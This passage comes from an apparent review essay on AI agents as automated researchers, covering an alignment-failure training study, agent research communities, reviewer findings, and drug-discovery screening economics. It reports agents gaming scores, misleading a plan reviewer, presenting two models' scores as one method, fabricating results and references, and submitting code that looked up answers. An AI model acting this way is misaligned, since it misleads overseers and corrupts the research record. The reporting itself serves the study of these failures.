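| Nothing shared at all | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full system had the best score in every column, but no row shows the effect of removing only the registry of dead ends. Removing it along with everything else the agents shared (last row) halved the score on cell communication and hardly affected the score on heart toxicity. In language-model training, agents with a complete shared record but fixed directions did no better than agents that shared nothing. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

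Adding more agents didn't reliably help either. Two agents did as well as nine on language-model training, and on one protein task two agents scored 0.874 while fourteen scored 0.506.

### Ten alignment failures

The most extensive experiment on a scored task concerns AI safety. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving or flattering users. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents that looked for ways to train ten such failures out of small language models. The experiment was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

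For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard.

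The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 on a benchmark and the trained one 0.9, the method has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, and a share of 0 on any benchmark would make the overall score 0. An agent therefore can't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

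For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which the team then implemented.

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | 0.0* |
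| Deception | 163 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 6.7* |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 3.5* |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | no human ideas |
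| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 221 | 26% | 7.4 |

\* No human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On the four failures where a human idea had a valid score above zero, they took an average of 8.6 hours.

The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents had about 150 attempts per failure. The agents took hours to get ahead in six of the seven cases, so they probably won by iterating rather than by starting with better ideas. Iterating cost about $4 an hour per agent in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

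Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The human scores contain much less of this bias because the team trained each human idea from three random starting points and no failure had more than seven human ideas.

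Tests that were not used in the search are a better guide. For every failure, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team then used this hidden benchmark to choose one leading method per failure and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted. The chosen methods also did better in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues did not use the audits to select anything, so the audits are the least open to selection bias of these tests.

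The variety of benchmarks was essential, because when agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. AutoScientists is a partial counterexample. It used data on one protein to improve a method for predicting the effects of mutations, and the improved method raised the average rank correlation across 217 data sets from 0.657 to 0.700. However, the starting method already worked across all of these data sets, and the improved method had a slightly worse average squared error, which the agents had not optimised.

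The agents' ideas were narrow. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods followed the same published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-flattering answers. Yet variety within a run showed no relation to success, and runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs without one. When the team accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas, which fits the earlier evidence that narrowness is a default developers can change. But novelty alone doesn't make a method good. One of these winners did much better in the audits than the ordinary winner, and another did worse.

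In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours writing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the comparison probably favours it.

### Gaming the score

An agent can raise its score without doing better research. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts for cheating and excluded 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one excluded attempt,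 a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The true rate of cheating may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases and most of the agents ran on that same model, which may miss some of its own tricks. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a cruder case. An agent had to improve a system that matches images to text and text to images. It trained one version that scored 79 per cent at matching images to text but 0.1 per cent at the reverse, and another with the opposite strengths. It then reported the two high scores as the result of a single method. Another agent copied files that earlier runs had left on the computer. The organisers caught both only by reading the records, because the scores looked fine.

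### Whether small gains add up

Almost everything agents have found on these tasks is a small improvement. One view is that machine learning has always advanced this way. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, examined a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record was less than 5 per cent faster than the one before. METR judged that shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new software library, accounted for about 21-fold of the speedup.

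Agents can produce gains of that size. Autoresearch made nanochat's training 12 per cent faster in two days, and thirty such gains in a row would make it roughly 31 times as fast. But gains get harder to find. AutoScientists lowered its score, where lower is better, by 0.020 in its first 50 experiments and by 0.005 in the next 93, so the later experiments each achieved about an eighth as much on average. The loop also misses pairs of changes that help only when combined, like those Fable 5 found in Prime Intellect's contest.

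The opposite view is that a fixed score excludes the changes that matter most, and the contest provides some support for it. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 in the speedup to ideas that contributors took directly from papers and libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. One record made training 30 per cent faster by switching to a newly released library that someone else had written. Many of the contest's small improvements therefore depended on larger advances made outside it.

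Scores from short runs on small models can also understate the value of the best ideas. METR cites research finding that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a small test, such an innovation may look no better than the alternatives. Some problems also have no score yet. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents can do nothing about an alignment failure that nobody has noticed or built a benchmark for.

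Still, the contest produced one breakthrough, so a fixed score doesn't rule them out. Its third record introduced Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used to train far larger models. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of them as deep. It adds that these four look much like other recent records, so they are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The count also ends before the strongest current models came out.

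An agent in a keep-or-discard loop would have kept Muon because it made training faster, but the agent would have had no way to tell that Muon was more important than the other changes it kept. In the contest, Muon accounted for only one of 77 faster times. Its importance became clear only when other teams tried it on models outside the contest.

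## Open-ended research without a score

Most scientific questions have no leaderboard. In open-ended research, the researcher has to choose the question, the evidence that would answer it and the standard of success. An agent doing this kind of research has no score it can use to check whether it is improving, and anyone judging its work has to read it.

The shadow evaluations covered two such projects in detail, too few to show how often agents do good work. Two much larger runs in 2026 published nearly everything their agents wrote, including the failures.

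### Two runs that published their failures

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the Fully Automated Research System of the company Analemma. They gave it nine topics in AI, such as continual learning and memory in agents, and let it run for 417 hours without human help. It wrote 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. More than half (94) were on topics the system had chosen outside the original nine.

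Each paper tests a single hypothesis. The system reads the literature, drafts a proposal, turns it into an ordered list of experiments, runs them one at a time and writes up the results. If the hypothesis fails, the system can publish the failure as a negative result. One of its better papers studied Attention Sorting, a technique that repeatedly reorders the documents in a model's prompt. The system tested whether correcting the model's bias towards certain positions would make a single round of sorting enough, and found that it would not.

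The second run was closer to a scientific community. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a paper server and chat rooms. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, and only 22.6 per cent reported support for their main hypothesis.

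That share would be very low for a human journal, because people don't publish most of their failures. It is still far above the 3 per cent of changes that helped in Karpathy's two-day run, but a hypothesis can be right without improving anything.

The experiment covered only research that a computer can do. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) points out that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, so the agents may have had more help than reported.

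### What reviewers made of the papers

Analemma recruited experienced volunteers to judge its papers, and 55 of them wrote 282 reviews covering 140 papers. They used the ICLR conference's rating scale, where 0 is a strong reject, 6 is the threshold for acceptance and 10 is a strong accept. The average rating was 3.17, and 16 of the 140 papers averaged 6.

Those 16 papers are weaker evidence than they seem, because 14 of them had only one reviewer. No reviewer gave any paper more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only 2 met that condition. About 15 per cent of the ratings for those 95 papers were 6s, so if reviewers had assigned ratings at random, one or two papers would still have received only 6s. The result is therefore no evidence that reviewers agreed on which papers were best.

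Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' comments by subject. They stress that reviewers praised execution more often than novelty, but reviewers also criticised execution more often:

| Subject | Reviews with praise | Reviews with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 57% | 9% |
| Method and soundness | 64% | 63% |
| Experiments | 61% | 93% |
| Results | 49% | 58% |
| Novelty and contribution | 32% | 38% |

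Reviewers evidently commented more on experiments than on novelty, both in praise and in criticism. They praised novelty in 54 per cent of the reviews that gave a 6 and in 22 per cent of those that gave a 0 or a 2. This difference between the stronger and weaker papers is a better sign that novelty was scarce. Every review that gave a 6 still criticised the experiments.

Reviewers gave these low ratings even though they had been instructed not to mark down short papers and to count the system's rigorous refutation of a well-motivated hypothesis as a full contribution. However, the reviewers were volunteers who chose which papers to review, and they read no human-written papers for comparison, so nobody knows how short papers by people would have scored under the same rules.

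### Checking each other's work

The agents in the larger community were often good at finding mistakes, including their own. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* quotes one correction that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested.

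In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, referees and editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code in each did not match the claims. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. Another study's prompt already contained the functions the model was supposed to find, and a third study's code replaced wrong answers with right ones.

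Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found that the answers to its benchmark had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent to 64.6 per cent, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

Referees that read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation openly. Their objections would therefore give an editor little help in distinguishing faulty drafts from corrected ones.

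A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Many of the criticisms identified real problems, but only running the code showed which ones did. In open-ended computational research, rerunning the code is the closest thing to a verifier, though it can't show whether a correct result matters.

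### Three kinds of experimental failure

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* describes ResearchArena, in which three agents each wrote 39 papers in 13 areas of computer science. Two people compared every paper with the agent's code and logs, and the team sorted the problems into three kinds:

- Fabricated results: the numbers, methods or settings in the paper don't match the agent's own files, or the references are false.
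- Underpowered experiments: the agent used one small data set, one model size or one random starting point where the claim needed several.
- Plan/execution mismatch: the agent left out comparisons or components that it had planned.

| Agent | Papers that mainly propose a method | Paper doesn't match files | False references | Underpowered | Plan mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 46% | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
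| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 13% | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 79% | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. Claude Code sometimes invented results after an experiment failed, and Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Such fabrication does the most damage to a record of failures, because it can turn a null result into a false discovery.

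The agents also differed in how often they proposed something new. Codex was the most honest of the three, but 87 per cent of its papers were empirical studies, often small pilots that proposed nothing new. Kimi Code mostly proposed methods, usually without sound evidence for them. Three agents are too few to establish a trade-off between careful work and new ideas, and Claude Code partly breaks the pattern. It proposed methods in almost half of its papers and had the fewest underpowered experiments. All three agents used models from early 2026, and stronger models have since replaced them.

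Agents can also get the numbers right and misread them. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, 552 of the 936 studies had abstracts that reported null results, and 68 per cent of these abstracts treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Power calculations and equivalence tests exist to prevent this mistake. Some of the effects may really be absent, but about 375 abstracts claimed a dead end on evidence that could not establish one. Other agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server sends when it refuses further requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

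Many apparent successes in an older experiment did not hold up on inspection. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines ideas from pairs of papers with ready-made code. It generated about 2,000 ideas on AI agents in virtual environments. An expert picked 50 and commented briefly on each, and the system tried each five times at an average cost of $4.23 a run. It flagged 19 results as possible discoveries.

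Three outside researchers read the system's papers, and a majority judged 13 of the 19 results sound and at least slightly new. One of the authors then read the code, repeated the experiments with more data, and rejected 7 of the 13. Three of those were effects that disappeared in the larger test. In another, an agent was supposed to plan its actions with a map of its surroundings, but it built the map and then moved at random.

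The system ran on a 2024 model, and 59 per cent of its runs never finished successfully. When Jansen and colleagues let it work on 100 ideas without human input, only about 2 gave results that passed their internal check. They warn that the experiments used too little data to detect any but the largest effects, so some of the ideas the system didn't flag may be good.

### From diagnosis to a new method

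A failed test often reveals a problem, and human researchers usually try to turn the problem into a method that solves it. Ahmad and colleagues looked for this step in continual learning, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. It was the most popular subject in their agent community. They compared the agents' 125 main studies on it with 166 human papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026:

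| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test the agent had built. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

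The comparison is uneven because conferences had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty and for beating earlier methods, while the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection. The human researchers could also abandon projects that weren't working, whereas the agent community published its failures.

A rough calculation shows how strong the selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. Suppose human projects were no more inventive than the agents', so that 20 per cent of them introduced something new. For 90 per cent of the accepted papers to do so, an inventive project would have to be

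(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 36

times as likely as an ordinary one to end up at a conference. For a fix that beats the strongest baseline, the same calculation gives a factor of 26. Selection surely explains part of the difference, but factors this large seem unlikely.

The agents also had limited equipment. Most of their experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the agents would have missed a method whose benefits appear only in large models.

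A second comparison avoids the conference filter. Two versions of Google's Gemini rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, without knowing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10:

| Quality | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
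| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty is small here, but the judges read only the text, which is a poor guide on its own. In the agent community's own tests, all 21 set-ups of text-only judges failed a simple check with scrambled words. AI reviewers can also understate real differences. In the ResearchArena study, human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points above rejected ones, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer put them only 0.25 points apart. A gap of 0.4 from such a judge could therefore reflect a much larger difference. The true difference in novelty probably lies between the two comparisons.

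The agents' high marks for rigour also call for caution. Maier explains that their overall advantage over the human preprints came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the preprints.

CodeScientist's results also lean towards diagnosis. Of its six surviving discoveries, two are improvements and four describe how language models behave. Three of those four describe weaknesses, such as a model's confidence being a poor guide to its accuracy. At least nine of the 13 rejected results claimed that something new had beaten a simpler alternative. The system often proposed methods, but its claims that they worked rarely held up. Improvements were harder to establish than weaknesses because they required a working method, a fair baseline and enough data to tell the two apart,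 rather than just careful measurement of one model.

### When the failed idea becomes the finding

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) follows four research ideas through a chain of AI agents at Lossfunk, a small research lab. People chose the fields, consulted outside experts on the best ideas, stopped most of the experiments that failed and helped edit the paper.

Attempts at three of the ideas failed, and in each case the coding agent had drifted from the plan. One idea combined a learned simulation of the world with a method of planning ahead. Training hit a time limit after 1 per cent of the steps, and the agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler standard one. Trehan and Chopra count these attempts as failures of the system, but the attempts provide little evidence against the ideas, because the agents never properly tested them.

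The fourth idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into misbehaving, with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary in meaning. Jailbreaks were expected to make the answers less consistent. The detector failed, and the agents found that models with stronger safety training can answer jailbreaks very consistently, so the detector classifies the prompts as harmless. The failure became the subject of the paper, which was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

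This failure is informative because the explanation warns others away from a whole family of detectors. But the paper stops at the same point as the continual-learning studies, without offering an alternative. The human reviewer found it sound but wrote that it would have been more significant if it had also explored alternatives. One of the three AI reviewers also noted that it proposed no replacement, while another gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses.

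### Credit for negative results

In the agent community, negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and other agents then cited them just as often. This is an improvement on human publishing. It also produced the kind of shared record needed for premise 2, that failures show where to look next.

The agents cited one another often, but this did not lead to cumulative progress. Chains of citations, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no longer than if the agents had cited at random. The agents evidently read about one another's failures but did not build on them for long.

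Equal credit for null results may even discourage researchers from looking for something that works. Suppose a baking journal gives a baker as much credit for showing that potato doesn't keep bread soft as for a recipe that does. The null result takes her a week and is almost certain to yield a paper, while the recipe might take a year and fail. If she wants credit, she does better to report the potato result and test turnips next than to work on the recipe.

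Agents have no careers to advance, so it is unclear whether they respond to credit in this way. But they do react to others' success when they can see it. In controlled trials in the same community, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

In ResearchArena, AI reviewers gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which the team thought human reviewers would not count as a strength. If AI systems review papers, a research community may therefore come to reward honesty about a small failed experiment more than a risky attempt at something new.

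One remedy is to fund follow-up work separately. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, where about ten thousand agents have worked and groups of them compete for grants. A panel scored about 150 proposals and funded a few dozen. When several groups independently tested the same claim and reached different answers, the agent in charge opened a new call for grant proposals to settle the dispute. Nobody outside the project has reviewed its papers, and its designers have not compared it with a community run by a central planner.

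### Models, budgets, instructions or incentives

Money for experiments does not seem to have been the main constraint at the scale of these studies. When the ResearchArena team repeated its GPU projects with Codex on eight newer and faster processors instead of one, the average score from reviewers with access to the code fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents in the shadow evaluations left more than half of their API credits unspent. A bigger budget helps only if the agent can use it well. But neither experiment gave an agent the months that people spend on a major project.

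The models clearly matter for honesty and care. ResearchArena gave its three agents the same short guidelines, yet the share of papers that didn't match the agent's files ranged from 5 to 77 per cent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* also blames the models for agents' general failure to question their own approach. Its main evidence is that the same failures recurred in all eight combinations of a model and a program to run it, across 800 attempts at 100 tasks, 70 of which had no score. However, six of the eight models ran in the same program, no model ran in more than one, and all eight followed the same six stages of work. The study shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up.

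If models are at fault, their training data may be one reason. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 overconfident in existing methods. Published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious approach fails, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn when it needs a new one.

Some of the instructions made the step to a new method less likely. FARS runs analysis experiments to explore the reasons for a result only if the main claim has passed its test. A failed hypothesis goes straight to the writing stage. This saves computing time, but an explanation of the failure might have suggested something better. The system also limits each paper to one hypothesis, so a better idea would need a new project. CodeScientist favoured ideas that it could build from ten pieces of sample code.

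Instructions can also help. The first laboratory's replication process appears to account for the agents' whole advantage in the ratings. In Chen and colleagues' work on alignment failures, agents produced more novel methods once novelty was required for acceptance. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tries requiring agents to run experiments for a minimum total time before stopping, and to include failed approaches and contradictory evidence in their final reports. The minimum time would have kept the TabPFN agent working, but might not have led it to a better idea.

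Times Higher Education reports that Ahmad and colleagues expect stronger models to remove many of the coding and execution errors but think original questions still depend on people. Jansen and colleagues call their six discoveries incremental and say they have no data on whether greater ones would require more ideas and riskier ones, or a different kind of system.

An experiment could separate these causes. Ahmad and colleagues have published the agents' code, data and reviews, so researchers could rerun the code, select the diagnoses that hold up, and ask both current agents and human experts to fix each problem. They could vary the budget and offer some of the agents more credit for a working method than for another negative result. If agents with a large budget, a clear instruction and a reason to follow it still produced further diagnoses instead of fixes, the models would be the most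 likely cause.

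## Laboratory science and drug discovery

A laboratory experiment needs materials and takes days or months, whereas a proof checker or a scoring program can often check an idea in minutes. The experiment also usually tests a proxy for what the researcher wants to know. Chemists looking for an Alzheimer's drug, for example, test compounds on proteins, cells and mice because they can't try thousands of them on patients. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, observes that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where verification is relatively fast.

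Drug discovery is the longest historical test of premise 3, that running many cheap trials will find rare successes. The industry spent decades making its early trials cheaper and running more of them.

### Faster screening, fewer drugs per dollar

In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to build many related molecules at once from a common set of parts. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that the method let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. High-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of compounds against a protein, became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

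Over the same decades, the industry got fewer and fewer drugs for its money. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Over 60 years that makes a fall of

2^(60/9) ≈ 100 times

Jack Scannell, then a drug-industry analyst, and his colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law on the steady improvement of computer chips. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell notes that DNA sequencing improved even faster than chips.

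Most of the cost of a new drug comes from failed candidates, and the expensive failures are the compounds that passed the early tests. Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* records Scannell's estimate that about 90 per cent of projects fail in people, presumably after working well in mice and cells. Although screening made it cheap to reject compounds, those that passed were no more likely to work than before.

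### What a slightly better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley explain this with predictive validity, the correlation between a test's scores and the outcome that matters. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. Suppose the baker presses each loaf after one day to guess how soft it will be after four. Her test is reliable if she always gets the same reading from the same loaf. It has high predictive validity only if the loaves that feel soft on day one are also the soft ones on day four. Pressing each loaf ten times would make her test more reliable but would not improve its predictive validity.

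The model works as follows:

1. Each candidate drug has a test score, Y, and a true quality, R, which is how well it would do in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is ρ.
2. A candidate is good if R reaches a threshold r.
3. The company develops the candidates whose score reaches a threshold y. If it screens more candidates for each place in development, it can set y higher.
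4. The share of chosen candidates that are good is P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are good. The model then gives these shares:

| Correlation between test and outcome | Good, if the company takes the best 1 in 1,000 | Good, if it takes the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising a test's correlation by 0.1 helps more than screening ten times as many candidates. The advantage is slight when the correlation starts at 0.4, but at 0.2 a company would have to screen nearly a thousand times as many candidates to match the same improvement. They suspect that most people in the field would regard a gain of 0.1 as small or impossible to detect.

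More screening helps when the test is good. At a correlation of 0.5, the tenfold increase adds 12 percentage points, compared with about one at 0.2. The model therefore supports premise 3 only if the cheap test tracks the real goal.

Several mediocre tests do not easily replace a good one either. In another calculation, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Finding one takes 33 candidates with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, and in both cases a smaller share of the candidates that pass are good. With four tests at 0.3, it takes about 739 candidates, and barely half of those that pass are good.

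An extra test can make the choices worse if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with the outcome in patients. A company takes this risk when it validates a new mouse test by checking that it agrees with its old cell test. The same problem arises when a second AI model is used to check the first and both tend to make the same mistakes.

Tests with different weaknesses are more useful together. Scannell now runs Etheros, a company developing a compound for brain diseases, and told Lubroth that he joined because the compound had worked in 12 blinded studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs with quite different injuries. Each model of the disease is probably wrong, but for different reasons. The argument is sensible, but Scannell has a stake in the compound, and only trials in people can show whether it works in them.

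### Other explanations for the decline

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry used up its best tests. A test that accurately predicts what happens in patients soon leads to good treatments, and the disease no longer needs much research. Researchers move on to diseases with poor tests and keep using those tests because they have nothing better. The average predictive validity of the tests in use falls, which can cancel out a huge gain in screening.

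The hypothesis is plausible, but the model shows only that a decline in predictive validity could have cancelled out the gains. Nobody has measured average validity over the decades, and Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that researchers never directly measure most of the correlations in their model.

The 2012 paper gave four causes, including over-reliance on molecular biology and mass screening. The other three would have raised the cost of a drug even if screening had worked perfectly. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of old ones, many of them cheap. Regulators have demanded more evidence since the thalidomide scandal led to a stricter American law in 1962. Companies with good returns got used to responding to problems by adding money and staff. Eroom's law alone is therefore not enough to show that cheap trials failed.

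The success rate in clinical trials is better evidence. According to Lubroth's summary, it stayed flat for fifty years despite the new tools, and Scannell and Bosley think drugs had become more likely to fail than in the 1970s. Tougher standards could explain part of this too, but if screening had greatly improved the candidates, a larger share of them should have succeeded.

Another common explanation is that earlier researchers already found the drugs that were easy to find. Scannell and Bosley object that this can become circular, because people judge how hard a drug is to find by how much it costs to find. They propose a more testable version, in which the easy drugs are those for diseases with good tests of drug candidates.

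Since 2010 the number of drugs per dollar has stopped falling, but it hasn't started to rise. Approvals increased from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests, rather than more tests, for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Financial returns may have recovered slightly in the last year or two. Scannell attributes this mainly to one class of drugs, the GLP-1s used for diabetes and obesity, which suggests that the value of new drugs has a heavy tail.

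### Whether AI changes the calculation

Scannell considers the new AI tools very useful but asks why they should succeed where sequencing and the other technologies did not. He says that some early AI companies chose biological tests because the tests were easy to automate, and that training AI on data from poor tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic tests and then use AI to get more out of them.

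Realistic tests can be useful even when they are slow. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist James Black's team developed drugs that reduce stomach acid partly by testing them in live animals. Each round was expensive and covered few compounds, but it measured the effect on acid, the amount of drug in the body and the side effects at once. Later teams that optimised compounds against a single protein often produced a molecule that bound it very tightly but was otherwise useless.

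Companies also struggle to put a price on a better test. Standard valuations assign each stage of development a fixed success rate and treat the stages as independent. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), on which Scannell worked with John Mellnik, criticises these valuations for ignoring the quality of decisions. Their alternative splits each success rate in two:

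P(pass) = P(good) × true-positive rate + P(bad) × false-positive rate

Suppose 10 per cent of a company's drugs are good, and a trial passes 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Then 26 per cent pass, and 31 per cent of those are good. If a better trial passes only 10 per cent of the bad drugs, the pass rate drops to 17 per cent, but 47 per cent of the drugs that pass are good. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would think the trial had got worse.

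### A fast laboratory that misread its results

The verifier can also fail at the bench. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software then decided from the X-ray pattern whether the target had formed, and if not, chose another recipe. (The use of failed syntheses to predict better ones is covered in "What failures reveal about where success lies".)

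In 2024 a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. The software had matched some patterns poorly. It had also treated different metal atoms as occupying separate, regular positions in the crystal, when in many products they were probably mixed at random. Such a mixture can be a known compound that looks like a new one. The A-Lab team later issued a correction.

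The reported hit rate of 71 per cent therefore mostly measured how often the software classified a synthesis as successful. Repeating the syntheses with the same software would have repeated the mistake. An expert can find such a mistake in 41 X-ray patterns, but would find it much harder to do so in 41,000.

### Hypotheses for people to test

When hypotheses are very easy to generate, most are never tested. An automated yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses, and only a few were tested in experiments.

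In May 2026, *Nature* published accounts of two systems that propose experiments for people to carry out. Robin, from the American non-profit FutureHouse, searches the literature for treatments and analyses the laboratory's results. Its main test case was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, proposed drugs that might do this, and used the results of the first round to choose the next round. It arrived at ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

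Google's Co-Scientist uses agents to criticise, rank and rewrite hypotheses in a tournament. It proposed treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs, some of which slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched one that researchers at Imperial College London had reached but not yet published.

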